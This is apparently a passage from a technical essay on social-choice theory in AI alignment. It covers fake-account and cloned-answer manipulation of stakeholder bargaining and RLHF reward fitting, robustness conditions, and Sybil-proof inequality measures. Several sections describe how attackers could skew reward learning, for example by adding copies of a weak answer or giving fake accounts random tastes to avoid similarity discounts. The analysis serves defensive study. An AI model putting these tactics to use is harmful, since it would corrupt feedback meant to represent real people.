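The repair creates a new way to gain, which Vidal-Puga acknowledges. Two players split a dollar equally. Player 2 then forms a coalition with a third player who contributes nothing and whose agreement nobody needs. If a coalition's chance of proposing depends on its size, player 1 now gets 1/3, player 2 gets 7/12 and the third player gets 1/12. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz had proposed a condition that rules this out, under which moving a player who contributes nothing from one coalition to another does not affect anyone else. Vidal-Puga disputes the condition with one of Hart and Kurz's own examples, in which negotiators who must check with their spouse may get a better deal because the other side has to convince two people.

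If the third person is a Sybil account that player 2 controls, player 2 receives both payoffs, totalling 2/3. Under the older model with one right per coalition, player 2 would get 1/2. A rule that counts members therefore protects real people who organise, but it also rewards anyone who adds fake members to a coalition. Ignoring the number of members removes that reward, but penalises real people for organising.

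*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2010) uses axioms, which are conditions the outcome should satisfy, and does not describe a negotiation. Vidal-Puga remarks that the right to talk has a clear meaning in a model where people take turns to propose, but not from an axiomatic viewpoint. The underlying conflict can still be expressed as a conflict between two conditions on outcomes. A developer might want a group's share not to depend on its size, and also want merging not to change what the members get. In the dollar game, the first condition gives the pair 1/2, the same as any other bargainer, and the second gives it 2/3.

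For stakeholder groups, the second condition means that a merged group keeps the combined weight of its parts, which population weights ensure. But in the federation of A and M, a weight of two makes the outcome worse for the third group and no better for M. The developer maximises (0.7x + 0.3y)²z, which gives x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1/3. A's reward doubles from 1/3 to 2/3 and M still gets nothing. The federation's weight determines its total reward, but the split between A and M depends on the average used to represent them.

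### Population monotonicity

A merger reduces the number of bargainers but leaves the people the same. When a newcomer arrives, the existing parties have to share what they had with one more. In 1983 the economist William Thomson proposed that none of them should gain from the arrival, a condition called population monotonicity.

Let P be the parties already present and Q a larger set that includes them. Let T be the set of reward combinations available to Q, with the disagreement point at 0. The combinations available to P alone are those that remain when the newcomers get nothing:

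$$S=\{x:\ (x,0)\in T\}.$$

A bargaining solution F, which picks one combination from every such set, is population monotonic if

$$F_i(T)\le F_i(S)\quad\text{for every party } i \text{ in } P.$$

The sets are convex, so parties can average outcomes. Any party can also throw away part of its reward, which matters a great deal for AI policies.

Two well-known solutions satisfy the condition. The egalitarian solution gives every party the same reward and makes it as large as possible. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its best possible reward and makes that fraction as large as possible. To prove the condition for Kalai–Smorodinsky, suppose that with the newcomers present, everyone gets a fraction λ of their best possible reward. If the newcomers give up their rewards, the others still have a fraction λ of their best, and this outcome belongs to S. So without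 the newcomers, the solution could have given everyone at least that fraction. The same reasoning works for the egalitarian solution.

Nash's solution fails population monotonicity, as the medical assistant example shows. A, the caveat group, and B, the direct group, each start with a reward of 1/2. If a newcomer C also wants caveats, the product becomes x²(1 − x), just as if A had registered twice, and A's reward rises to 2/3. Every power mean in the earlier cloning table except the minimum also fails, because A gained from a second registration in each of those rows.

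A can gain from a newcomer whose preferences only partly match its own. Suppose C only benefits from long clinical answers, which give C a reward of 1, A a reward of 0.8 and B nothing. The developer can now choose among plain answers, answers with caveats and clinical answers. The Nash product is largest when the assistant gives clinical answers two thirds of the time and plain answers one third of the time. A's reward is then 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53, up from 0.5 without C, even though the assistant no longer gives the answers A likes best. In this example, A gains whenever its reward from clinical answers is above 0.75.

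This gives A a reason to recruit C. A doesn't need fake accounts, because C may be a real group that nobody had thought to include. A can truthfully argue that the list of stakeholders is incomplete, while B, whose reward falls to 1/3, has a reason to argue that it's long enough. If the incumbents have any say over admissions, each will tend to support newcomers who agree with it, whether or not they should be included.

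### Why the condition does not stop cloning

A developer might conclude that any population monotonic rule is safe against clones. There are two reasons why it is not.

Population monotonicity applies to each registered party separately, without adding up the rewards of parties that belong to the same person. If three parties instead of two divide a dollar equally, each incumbent's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which satisfies the condition. But if the third party is a second identity of the first, that person now gets 2/3 in total. This problem arises when people divide money, computing time or anything else among themselves, but not when everyone lives under one policy. In that case, a person's two accounts get the same answers, and counting that person's reward twice would not make the answers any better for them.

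The difficulty with a single policy comes from the assumption that parties can throw reward away. Suppose caveats can be about doses or drug interactions, and A is happy with either. A recruits two allies, C, who gets a reward of 1 only from dose caveats, and D, who gets a reward of 1 only from interaction caveats. A developer who maximises the minimum reward uses plain answers, dose caveats and interaction caveats a third of the time each. B, C and D each get 1/3, but A gets 2/3, up from 1/2 before the allies arrived.

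The egalitarian solution is still formally population monotonic, because it assigns 1/3 to A and assumes that A discards any reward above that, but the trained assistant has no way to take the extra reward away from A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same problem in this example, since the best possible reward is 1 for all four parties. Max-min training is therefore immune to exact copies of a group, but A can still gain from allies who agree with it about caveats but disagree with each other about which ones to include.

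The condition would be too strict if applied to the rewards people actually get. In the original example with two kinds of answer, any newcomer who changes the share of caveats helps either A or B, so the only rule that meets the condition ignores newcomers. That rule would prevent manipulation by cloning, but it would also deny a say to every real group that arrives late. Population monotonicity is better suited to dividing a fixed stock of goods than to choosing a shared policy.

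### Measuring what one participant does to the others

Since a newcomer to a shared model usually helps some people and harms others, it's useful to know how much. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* defines the participation externality of person n on person m as

$$\Gamma_{n,m}=U_m(\hat\theta)-U_m(\hat\theta_{-n}),$$

where θ̂ is the model trained on everyone's data and θ̂₋ₙ is the model trained without n, with the other people's weights scaled up to fill the gap. U_m is m's average reward from the model's choices, compared with picking one of two options at random. A positive value means that m benefits from n's participation. Population monotonicity would require every value to be zero or negative.

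The paper estimates these effects from real choices in four domains. For each person, it fits a reward function that is a weighted sum of features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, and computes the resulting policies. To check the estimates, it randomly splits each person's choices into two halves, calculates the externalities from each half and correlates the results.

| Dataset | What people chose between | Features | Choices per person | Correlation between halves |
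|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Patients who need a kidney | 5 | 480 | 0.90 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 7 | 45 | 0.46 |
| Community Alignment | Answers from language models | 15 | 57 | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 20 | 69 | 0.08 |

Only the kidney estimates are precise enough to show reliably who affects whom. The correlations rise roughly with the number of choices per feature, which is 96 for the kidney data and between 3 and 7 for the others. The full data would give somewhat steadier estimates than either half, but for Moral Machine the estimated effect of one named person on another is mostly noise.

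Community Alignment, the dataset closest to ordinary RLHF, contains more than 200,000 judgments from over 3,000 annotators in five countries. The paper analyses the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices. It averages their externalities within demographic groups and shows the results as heat maps, one for the policy that maximises total welfare and one for ordinary RLHF. The text gives no figures for particular groups, so it does not support claims such as one age group's participation harming another. Averaging removes much of the random error but hides differences within groups, so the paper also shows a sample of 100 individuals.

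The paper also studies a policy that maximises total welfare while ensuring that nobody loses more than 5% of the best reward they could get. Almost all of the participation externalities come from the few people for whom this limit is binding. When one of them leaves the dataset, their limit no longer applies and everyone else does better.

Suppose that in the medical example 99 annotators want plain answers, one wants caveats, and all feel equally strongly. Maximising total welfare gives x = 0. The person who wants caveats gains x − 1/2 over random choice, which is at most 1/2, so the 5% limit requires x to be at least 0.475. This reduces the gain of each of the other 99 from 0.5 to 0.025. A single fake account would have the same effect, and a second would add nothing. The limit is meant to protect people with unusual preferences, and it can only do that by giving one person this much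 influence, so the developer has to be sure that the person exists.

The paper also proposes a limit in the other direction, which reduces the relative weight of people whose participation costs the others too much. It checks each person by looking at the welfare of everyone else. Both this check and the externality remove one participant at a time, so they are weak against clones. Suppose 110 people want plain answers, 100 want caveats, and someone adds 20 fake accounts that also want caveats. Maximising total welfare now gives x = 1. If the developer leaves out any one fake account, the caveat side still leads by 119 to 110 and the policy stays the same, so each fake account has a participation externality of zero. The measure detects the clones only if the developer removes them together, since leaving out all 20 would change x from 1 to 0.

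## Duplicate answers and duplicate people: independence of clones in reward learning

So far, a clone has meant an extra group or account. In voting theory it usually means an extra candidate, and the best-known condition on clones, independence of clones, requires that adding one not change who wins. When annotators compare a model's answers, the answers are the candidates. Near-copies of answers are common, so the condition applies directly to RLHF, but it helps much less against copied people.

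### Tideman's condition

Under plurality voting, where each voter names one candidate, a candidate with 55% support can lose to a rival with 45% because a lookalike enters the race and takes 25 of the 55 points. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, generalised the requirement that a rule should not suffer from such vote splitting. His condition applies to ranked ballots, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, restate it as follows. A set K of candidates is a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone from outside K between two members of K. Voters may order the clones among themselves as they like. A voting rule is independent of clones if two things hold whenever an organiser strikes one member of K off the ballot:

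- A candidate outside K wins afterwards exactly if that candidate won before.
- Some member of K wins afterwards exactly if some member of K won before.

Borda count fails independence of clones. With m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to their favourite, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer a to b and 38 prefer b to a, so a wins. Then b₂ enters, and every voter ranks it directly below b. Now b wins with 138 points to a's 124, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

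| Candidate | Points with two candidates | Points after b₂ enters |
|---|---|---|
| a | 62 | 124 |
| b | 38 | 138 |
| b₂ | – | 38 |

Candidate b wins because all 100 voters, including the 62 who prefer a, now rank it above at least one other candidate. The same paper proves that enough clones can overturn any Borda victory, as long as one voter prefers the loser. If P out of n voters prefer b, then b needs more than n/P − 2 such clones to win. With 100 voters, a candidate with ten supporters needs nine clones, and a candidate with one supporter needs 99.

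Copying a candidate hurts that candidate under plurality and helps it under Borda. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats head to head, and the Kemeny–Young rule also fail independence of clones. Tideman proposed ranked pairs, which almost always passes. It builds the collective ranking from head-to-head results, starting with the largest margins. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, added a tie-breaking rule that removes the remaining exceptions. Schulze's method passes too. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove that, among runoff rules that score candidates by rank and eliminate the weakest, it is the only one with an independence-of-clones property.

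### Why reward models rank like Borda count

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that independence of clones may matter little for choosing a restaurant, because restaurants are rarely near-copies of each other, whereas chatbot answers often are. The paper adds that Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF use implicitly, "badly violates" the condition.

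The connection comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which developers fit to annotators' comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove it for an idealised case with one prompt, where the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other one and can give every answer its own score. When the fit is as good as it can be, each answer y satisfies

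$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right],$$

where z is a random answer from the pool that annotators compare. The left side is the answer's Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers it to a random rival. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict. It rises with r(y), and the same formula applies to every answer, so one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Ernst Zermelo had found the equation by 1929, while working out how to rank players in tournaments.

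The rival z comes from the pool, so every answer's score depends on what the pool contains. In practice, the pool consists mostly of answers sampled from a language model, which tends to repeat a few ideas in many different phrasings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants of an answer then reflects sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Some copies may be deliberate, and Procaccia and colleagues cite both adversarial manipulation and accidental repetition as reasons to care about them.

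Real reward models only approximate Borda count, because they are trained on few comparisons and must score all answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that such a model can score an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Many developers also replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's choice before fitting. In the idealised case, the fitted model then ranks answers by Copeland's rule, which is also sensitive to clones.

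Later training can magnify small errors in the rewards. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how hard the developer optimises. If a few extra copies shift the reward gap between two answers by 0.1, their relative probability changes by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 20.

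### How one copied answer changes the winner

Procaccia and colleagues use an example with three answers and three types of people to prove that the standard fit is sensitive to clones. The fit includes a small penalty on large rewards (regularisation), which does not change the Borda ranking. The last two columns sum each answer's win probabilities against all answers in the pool, counting 0.5 against itself.

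| Answer | Reward for type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Borda score | Borda score after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Answer b beats c 64% of the time, and a beats c 45% of the time. A second copy of c therefore adds 0.64 to b's score and 0.45 to a's, so b overtakes a while c stays last.

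This differs from the textbook election, where b won by adding b₂, an inferior version of itself. Every voter ranked b₂ below b, so b gained a full point from each of them. People who choose between two equally good answers pick each about half the time, so a copy of b adds only 0.5 to b's score. It adds 0.64 to a's score, because a beats b 64% of the time, and a's lead grows from 0.09 to 0.23. Someone who wants b to win would therefore do better to add many copies of c, the answer that b beats most easily. If the pool has only two distinct answers, exact copies can't reverse their order.

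The problem comes from pooling different people into one reward function. If everyone were of type 1, the Bradley–Terry model would describe the choices correctly, and the fit would recover type 1's rewards however many copies of c were in the pool, apart from the slight effect of the penalty. A developer who fits the three types separately and then averages their rewards by population gets 2.53 for a, 2.30 for b and 2.07 for c, with or without copies. Zhong and colleagues' method, which learns a reward function for each party, therefore offers some protection against copied answers if each party's members agree, but none against copied parties.

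### Weighting answers by how much space they cover

A developer can merge exact copies before training. This doesn't work for answers that differ by a synonym or a reordered sentence, because there is no clear line between a copy and a new answer. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that, when an answer is added within ε of an existing one, the two get rewards within δ of each other and no existing answer's reward changes by more than δ. This condition protects every reward, not only the winner as Tideman's does.

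Distance here means distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. The developer also chooses a space S that stands for all possible answers. The weight w(y) of an answer is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the pool. Procaccia and colleagues then minimise

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

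where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result ranks answers by a weighted win rate, in which beating an answer in a crowded part of the space counts for little. If the answers are evenly spread, all weights are equal and the method gives the same rewards as the standard fit.

Suppose S is a square with sides of length 1 and the pool contains answers at three of its corners. Procaccia and colleagues calculate the weights before and after someone adds a near-copy of the third answer.

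| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes almost all of the original's weight. Together they hold 0.420, slightly more than the original held alone, and this gain shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original. In the example with three types of people, if answers a, b and c start with equal weights and c shares its third with its copy, the weighted win rates of a, b and c are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so a stays in front.

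By the main theorem, the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if people's rewards do not jump between nearby answers and the win rates in the data match those in the population. The proof takes ε proportional to δ², so halving the permitted change in rewards requires a copy to be four times closer. The constant also gets worse as the smallest weight in the pool shrinks. Each added copy shrinks some weights, so the guarantee weakens as copies are added.

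Stable rewards can still be wrong. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover a population's average reward from comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two types of people. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone. If answer b is worth 0.69 to everyone, people pick b two thirds of the time. If b is instead worth 6.91 to half of them and −0.69 to the other half, people still pick b two thirds of the time, but its average reward is 3.11. Because the comparisons are the same, the weighted fit can't distinguish the two populations either.

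### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on answers to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the answers, each focused on one topic, and simulated the annotators, whose preferences followed the same pattern as in the proof.

| Topic | 40% of annotators | 30% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
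| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

Two datasets each had 1,000 comparisons between answers on randomly drawn topics. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of answers about eating from a third to about half. The researchers trained small neural networks on each dataset, averaged the results over 20 runs, and compared the mean reward for each topic.

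With the standard fit, romance had the highest reward in the first dataset and art in the second, the same switch from a to b as in the proof. With the weighted fit, the mean rewards were roughly the same in both datasets. The researchers estimated the weights by sampling 100,000 random points from S, which they took to be a cube in embedding space. Many points in the cube may not correspond to any sensible answer, so they repeated the test with a narrower space around the observed answers, and romance had the highest reward in both datasets.

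The result supports the method under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. The theorem assumes enough comparisons for every pair of answers, but here each answer appeared in only one comparison. The weighted fit also handled looser copies than the proof covers, since texts about restaurants are not paraphrases of texts about food. However, the researchers designed the topics and tastes to produce a problem, and they used a language model in place of people. They say that the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may be more balanced.

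### Copies in other methods and in model rankings

Halpern and colleagues describe the weighted fit's guarantee as relative to the chosen embedding, distance measure and space S, so the developer no longer has to find duplicates but has to decide when two answers are similar. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, which Procaccia and colleagues describe as independent work with a different weighting scheme, leaves the same choice open. The paper requires weights to be shared among clones, to treat all items alike and to change continuously as items move, and it gives a general way to construct such weights in Euclidean space. Its suggested uses include weighting the questions in voting-advice applications, where several questions on one issue would otherwise give that issue extra influence.

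Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, avoids single rewards by training a model towards a maximal lottery. This is a random mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Halpern and colleagues note that exact clones don't change a maximal lottery but approximate ones can, however close. Suppose answer y beats every other answer, so the lottery always picks it. If someone adds a near-copy that also beats all the others and that 50.1% of people prefer to y, the lottery moves entirely to the copy. This breaks the formal condition, which requires similar treatment for similar answers, but users would hardly notice because they get nearly the same answer.

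Repeated prompts cause the same problem in rankings of AI models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) added up to 1,000 near-copies of prompts on which one Gemini model did badly. The models' Elo ratings became increasingly skewed, while ratings from a game-theoretic method that ignores exact copies changed only gradually. The paper warns that the language model judging the answers may favour Gemini models.

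*Deviation Ratings* (2025) traces this family of methods to Nash averaging, which extends maximal lotteries to other kinds of scores. In Nash averaging, one player picks a model and the other picks a task. Repeating a task gives the second player no new option, so evaluators can include every available test without first removing overlaps. Payoff ratings, an earlier extension to games with more players, don't guarantee this, but the paper proposes a general rating method that does.

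In a model ranking, the prompts act as voters, and ignoring repeated prompts makes sense if each prompt tests a skill. It makes less sense if the prompts come from users, because a thousand similar requests show what people need. A similar problem arises with the weighted reward fit when a developer treats each question-answer pair as one item, as Procaccia and colleagues allow. The questions people ask most would then lie in crowded regions and get the least weight per comparison.

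### Sixty people who agree

A copied answer adds almost no information, because people's opinions of the original already show what they think of the copy. But a second person with the same opinion has as much claim to a say as the first. Voting theory treats the two cases separately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* lists false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody should gain by taking part under several identities, as a separate concept from independence of clones.

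Suppose 100 accounts give feedback to the medical assistant, and each counts as a separate party. Sixty want plain answers and agree about everything else. The other 40 want caveats but differ on tone, length and layout. If the developer maximises the Nash product with equal weights, 60% of answers are plain. If near-identical parties share one weight instead, the 60 count as one party against 40, and the share of plain answers falls to 1/41, or about 2%. At p = −1, the same change lowers the share from 55% to 14%.

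The earlier example of two united camps, of 100 and 300 people, ended in a tie under such weights. Here the minority wins almost everything because its members disagree about matters unrelated to caveats.

The discount would be correct if one person had controlled all 60 accounts. The table compares three cases, with the shares of plain answers at p = 0.

| Who controls the 60 accounts | Counting each real person once | Counting each account once | Similarity weights |
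|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 60% | 60% | 2% |
| 10 people, with 50 extra accounts | 20% | 60% | 2% |
| 1 person, with 59 extra accounts | 2% | 60% | 2% |

The feedback is the same in all three rows, so any rule that uses only preferences must give the same result in each. A milder discount, such as counting a cluster of 60 as √60 (about 7.7), doesn't help. The share of plain answers would then be 16% in every row, which is too low if the cluster is 60 people and too high if it is one person.

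The developer's choice of distance measure also changes the result. If the developer compares people only on whether they want caveats, the 40 form a single cluster too, and the assistant gives plain answers half the time. Including tone and layout lowers this to 2%. The choice of embedding affects which texts get a high reward when the items are answers, and determines whose opinions count when the items are people.

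Honest people are also less likely than attackers to avoid the discount. An attacker who knows the rule can give each fake account random tastes in layout while keeping the same view on caveats, and loses nothing by doing so if they are indifferent about layout. All 60 accounts then keep their full weight and plain answers return to 60%, whereas 60 sincere people with the same tastes would stay at 2%.

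Treating annotators as sources of evidence about which answer is best doesn't by itself justify the discount, because agreement among people who judge independently makes the evidence stronger. Ten doctors who separately recommend the same dose are more convincing than one. Ten matching recommendations add nothing to the first only if the other nine doctors copied it, and the recommendations alone don't show whether they did.

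### When copies really are copies

The analogy works better for organisations under equal group weights. When four associations with the same views each count as much as any other group, the number of associations reflects how people chose to organise, much as the number of paraphrases reflects how a model phrased an idea. If the developer makes the four share one weight, the caveat group's reward at p = 0 falls back from 0.8 to 0.5. No group loses influence based on its membership size, because equal group weights already ignored size.

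Giving similar groups a shared weight can still be unfair to distinct groups that happen to agree. Suppose a nurses' association and a pharmacists' association both want caveats, and a patients' association wants plain answers. With equal weights, two thirds of the answers carry caveats, compared with half if the two professional bodies share one weight. Whether they should share one depends on why each was included. If the developer wants to hear from each profession, their agreement is no reason to merge them, but there is a good case for merging if they have the same members and funders. Similar preferences are a good reason to check these facts, but they don't justify merging groups on their own.

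A side can also gain weight by adding an organisation that is similar, but not identical, to one it already has. Suppose the developer places organisations on a line from 0 (no caveats) to 1 (always caveats) and weights each by the part of the line closest to it. With one organisation at each end, both have a weight of 0.5. If the caveat side adds a moderate association at 0.8, the new association gets 0.5 and the organisation at 1 keeps 0.1, so the caveat side's total rises to 0.6 and the plain side's falls to 0.4. The theorem about approximate clones doesn't rule this out, since it only covers copies that are close enough.

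The developer doesn't need a distance measure for accounts that share a controller. If records show that ten people control the 60 accounts, the accounts can share ten weights, just as the parts of a split group can share its old weight. The assistant then gives plain answers 20% of the time, as it should. Disguising the extra accounts by having them report different tastes doesn't change this.

The developer could look for such accounts by comparing individual choices instead of fitted rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest people with identical rewards still sometimes choose differently. If each picks the better answer 80% of the time, two of them agree on a given comparison with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on all of 30 shared comparisons with probability about one in 100,000. Identical records would therefore suggest copying, even though identical reward functions would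 not. The test requires annotators to see the same comparisons, and it catches only careless attackers, since a script can also make random mistakes.

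## Measuring inequality when one person holds several accounts

Economists who measure wealth inequality often see accounts but not their owners, just as a developer may see 60 accounts without knowing whether they belong to 60 people. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) prove that no measure can ignore extra accounts and still respond to inequality in the usual way. A power mean with p below 1 also rewards equality, but only part of the theorem applies to AI objectives, because a person who opens a second account has to divide their wealth but not their satisfaction with an AI assistant. The theorem therefore does not rule out every AI objective that favours the worse off and resists cloning.

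### Hidden owners and visible accounts

In the model, n people own amounts w₁, w₂, …, which an observer such as a tax auditor can't see. The observer sees m accounts holding ρ₁, ρ₂, …. A hidden table links them: Rᵢⱼ is the fraction of person i's wealth that sits in account j. The table has to satisfy

$$\sum_j R_{ij}=1\ \text{ for every person } i,\qquad \rho_j=\sum_i R_{ij}\,w_i\ \text{ for every account } j,$$

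so the accounts always add up to what the people own. Someone can spread wealth over several accounts, open empty ones or share an account with others, but nobody can appear to own more in total.

People hold several accounts for many reasons. Bitcoin.org advises users to use a new address for each payment to protect their privacy. Wealthy people hold assets through shell companies. "Airdrop farmers" open many accounts to collect rewards that blockchain platforms give to each user. All of these practices change inequality statistics, even if the people involved don't intend it.

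The best-known statistic is the Gini coefficient. For k accounts holding x₁, …, xₖ it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2k\sum_i x_i},$$

which is 0 when all accounts hold the same amount and close to 1 when one of many accounts holds everything. Commentators have called Bitcoin more unequal than any human society because its coefficient is 0.88. But adding s empty accounts to n existing ones changes G to (nG + s)/(n + s). If everyone owned the same amount of Bitcoin and kept nine empty addresses for each one in use, the coefficient would be 0.9. This doesn't mean that Bitcoin wealth is equal, only that a figure of 0.88 for addresses says little about people.

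### Two splits with opposite effects

Suppose two people own 10 each, and one of them moves 1 into a new account. An observer now sees three accounts holding 10, 9 and 1. The differences between them are 1, 9 and 8, which add up to 18. The formula counts each pair twice, so the Gini coefficient is G = 36/(2 × 3 × 20) = 0.30, up from 0 before the split. Yaish and colleagues use this example to show that splitting can raise measured inequality, so the measured figure is not necessarily a lower bound on the true one.

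Some other splits do lower G. If one person owns 15 and the other 5, then G = 20/(2 × 2 × 20) = 0.25. If the richer person splits the 15 equally among three accounts, the observer sees four accounts with 5 each, and G falls to 0. If the poorer person splits the 5 equally between two accounts instead, G rises to 0.42.

The Atkinson measure is one minus the ratio of a power mean to the arithmetic mean. The power mean's exponent is p = 1 − ε, where ε is the inequality aversion. At ε = 1, the power mean is the geometric mean. The accounts 10, 9 and 1 have a geometric mean of 4.48 and an arithmetic mean of 6.67, so the measure is 1 − 4.48/6.67 = 0.33.

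| Accounts | Gini | Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | Atkinson, ε = 1 | Atkinson, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 15, 5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both splits change the Atkinson measure more when ε is larger, that is, when p is lower. When a stakeholder group was cloned, by contrast, A's gain from extra registrations shrank as p fell. Moving 1 out of an account of 10 creates a new poor account, and an inequality-averse measure is very sensitive to poor accounts. A clone has the same reward as the original, so it adds nobody poorer.

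### The standard axioms

An inequality measure here is any continuous function that turns a list of amounts, of any length, into a number. Economists usually expect it to have four properties.

- **Transfer principle:** inequality falls when a richer person gives money to a poorer one, as long as the giver doesn't end up poorer than the receiver. In the weak version, inequality must not rise.
- **Symmetry:** it doesn't matter who holds which amount, so (5, 10) and (10, 5) are equally unequal.
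- **Population insensitivity:** copying the whole population changes nothing, so (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) are equally unequal.
- **Scale independence:** multiplying every amount by the same number changes nothing, so the currency doesn't matter.

Yaish and colleagues add Sybil-proofness. A measure is Sybil-proof if its value stays the same however people spread their wealth over accounts.

### Why a Sybil-proof measure sees only the total

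No Sybil-proof measure of inequality satisfies the transfer principle. Suppose one person owns everything, an amount of 1, and can hold it in accounts of 0.9 and 0.1 or in two accounts of 0.5. A Sybil-proof measure must have the same value in both cases. But accounts of 0.9 and 0.1 could also belong to two different people, and if the richer one gave the other 0.4, they would have 0.5 each. The transfer principle requires measured inequality to fall after that transfer. Because the measure depends only on the account balances, which are the same whether the accounts belong to one person or two, it can't meet both requirements.

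A weaker requirement, the egalitarian zero principle, fails too. Under it, the measure must be 0 if and only if everyone has the same amount. If two people own 5 and 10, the measure must be above 0. But if the richer one splits the 10 evenly between two accounts, the accounts hold 5, 5 and 5, and the measure must be 0.

The same argument shows that a Sybil-proof measure can depend only on the total, since any list of accounts with a total of T could belong to one person who owns T. Conversely, every measure that depends only on the total is Sybil-proof, because splitting can't change the total. (Read literally, the paper's definition of this class also requires different totals to have different values, but the paper counts constant measures as members.) Measures that depend only on the total give a country where one person owns everything the same value as an equally rich country where everyone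 owns the same amount.

This measure satisfies symmetry and the weak transfer principle, but only because it ignores who owns what. People also can't manipulate it by pooling their wealth in one account, a property that Sybil-proofness doesn't require.

Adding either scale independence or population insensitivity leaves only constant measures. If a measure depends only on the total and doesn't change when all amounts are multiplied by the same positive number, every positive total has the same value. For population insensitivity, suppose a person who owns T splits it into two accounts of T/2, which doesn't change the measure. Those two accounts are a doubled copy of a single account with T/2, so by population insensitivity T and T/2 have the same value. Repeating this shows that T/4, T/8 and so on also have that value. Because the measure is continuous, it must equal the value at 0, whatever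 T was. A measure that is always 0 satisfies every condition except the strict versions of the transfer and egalitarian zero principles, but it can't distinguish between any two populations.

### Gini, Atkinson and generalised entropy

As a result, none of the common measures is Sybil-proof. The Gini coefficient, for example, is 0 for any list of equal positive amounts, including a list with one entry. A Sybil-proof measure with that property would be 0 for every list, but the Gini coefficient of (1, 0) is 1/2.

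The generalised entropy family includes the two Theil indices, and the Atkinson measure is a transformation of some of its members. For most values of its parameter c, a member is

$$\frac{1}{k\,c(c-1)}\sum_i\left(\Big(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\Big)^{c}-1\right),$$

where μ is the average amount. The Theil L index, the member at c = 0, is the average of ln(μ/xᵢ). All these measures are scale independent and not constant, so none is Sybil-proof. In the first split above, the Theil L index rises from 0 to 0.40.

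Economists value the generalized entropy family of inequality indices because it is decomposable, meaning they can calculate a country's inequality from the inequality, average wealth and population of its regions, without individual records. When one person splits their wealth between accounts that are counted as separate people, all three inputs can be distorted. For example, a region whose only resident owns 10 has an inequality of 0, an average of 10 and a population of 1. If the resident splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, the region's Theil L index rises to 0.51, its average falls to 5 and its population is counted as 2.

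### Copying everyone and copying one party

Population insensitivity means that a measure stays the same when every group is duplicated equally. The Gini, Atkinson and Theil measures have this property, as does a power mean with equal group weights, but it doesn't protect against cloning only some groups. The geometric mean of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 stays at 0.431 if every group registers twice, but it rises to 0.503 if only the group at 0.8 does.

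A symmetric measure with this property depends only on the fraction of accounts at each level. If one group holds a third of the accounts, doubling only its registrations raises its fraction to a half, but doubling every account doesn't change the fractions. This is why A's reward returned to one half in the multi-party example once both groups had registered four times.

### From divided wealth to copied satisfaction

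Yaish and colleagues don't discuss AI training, so the results from here on are inferences from their proof methods, not their theorems.

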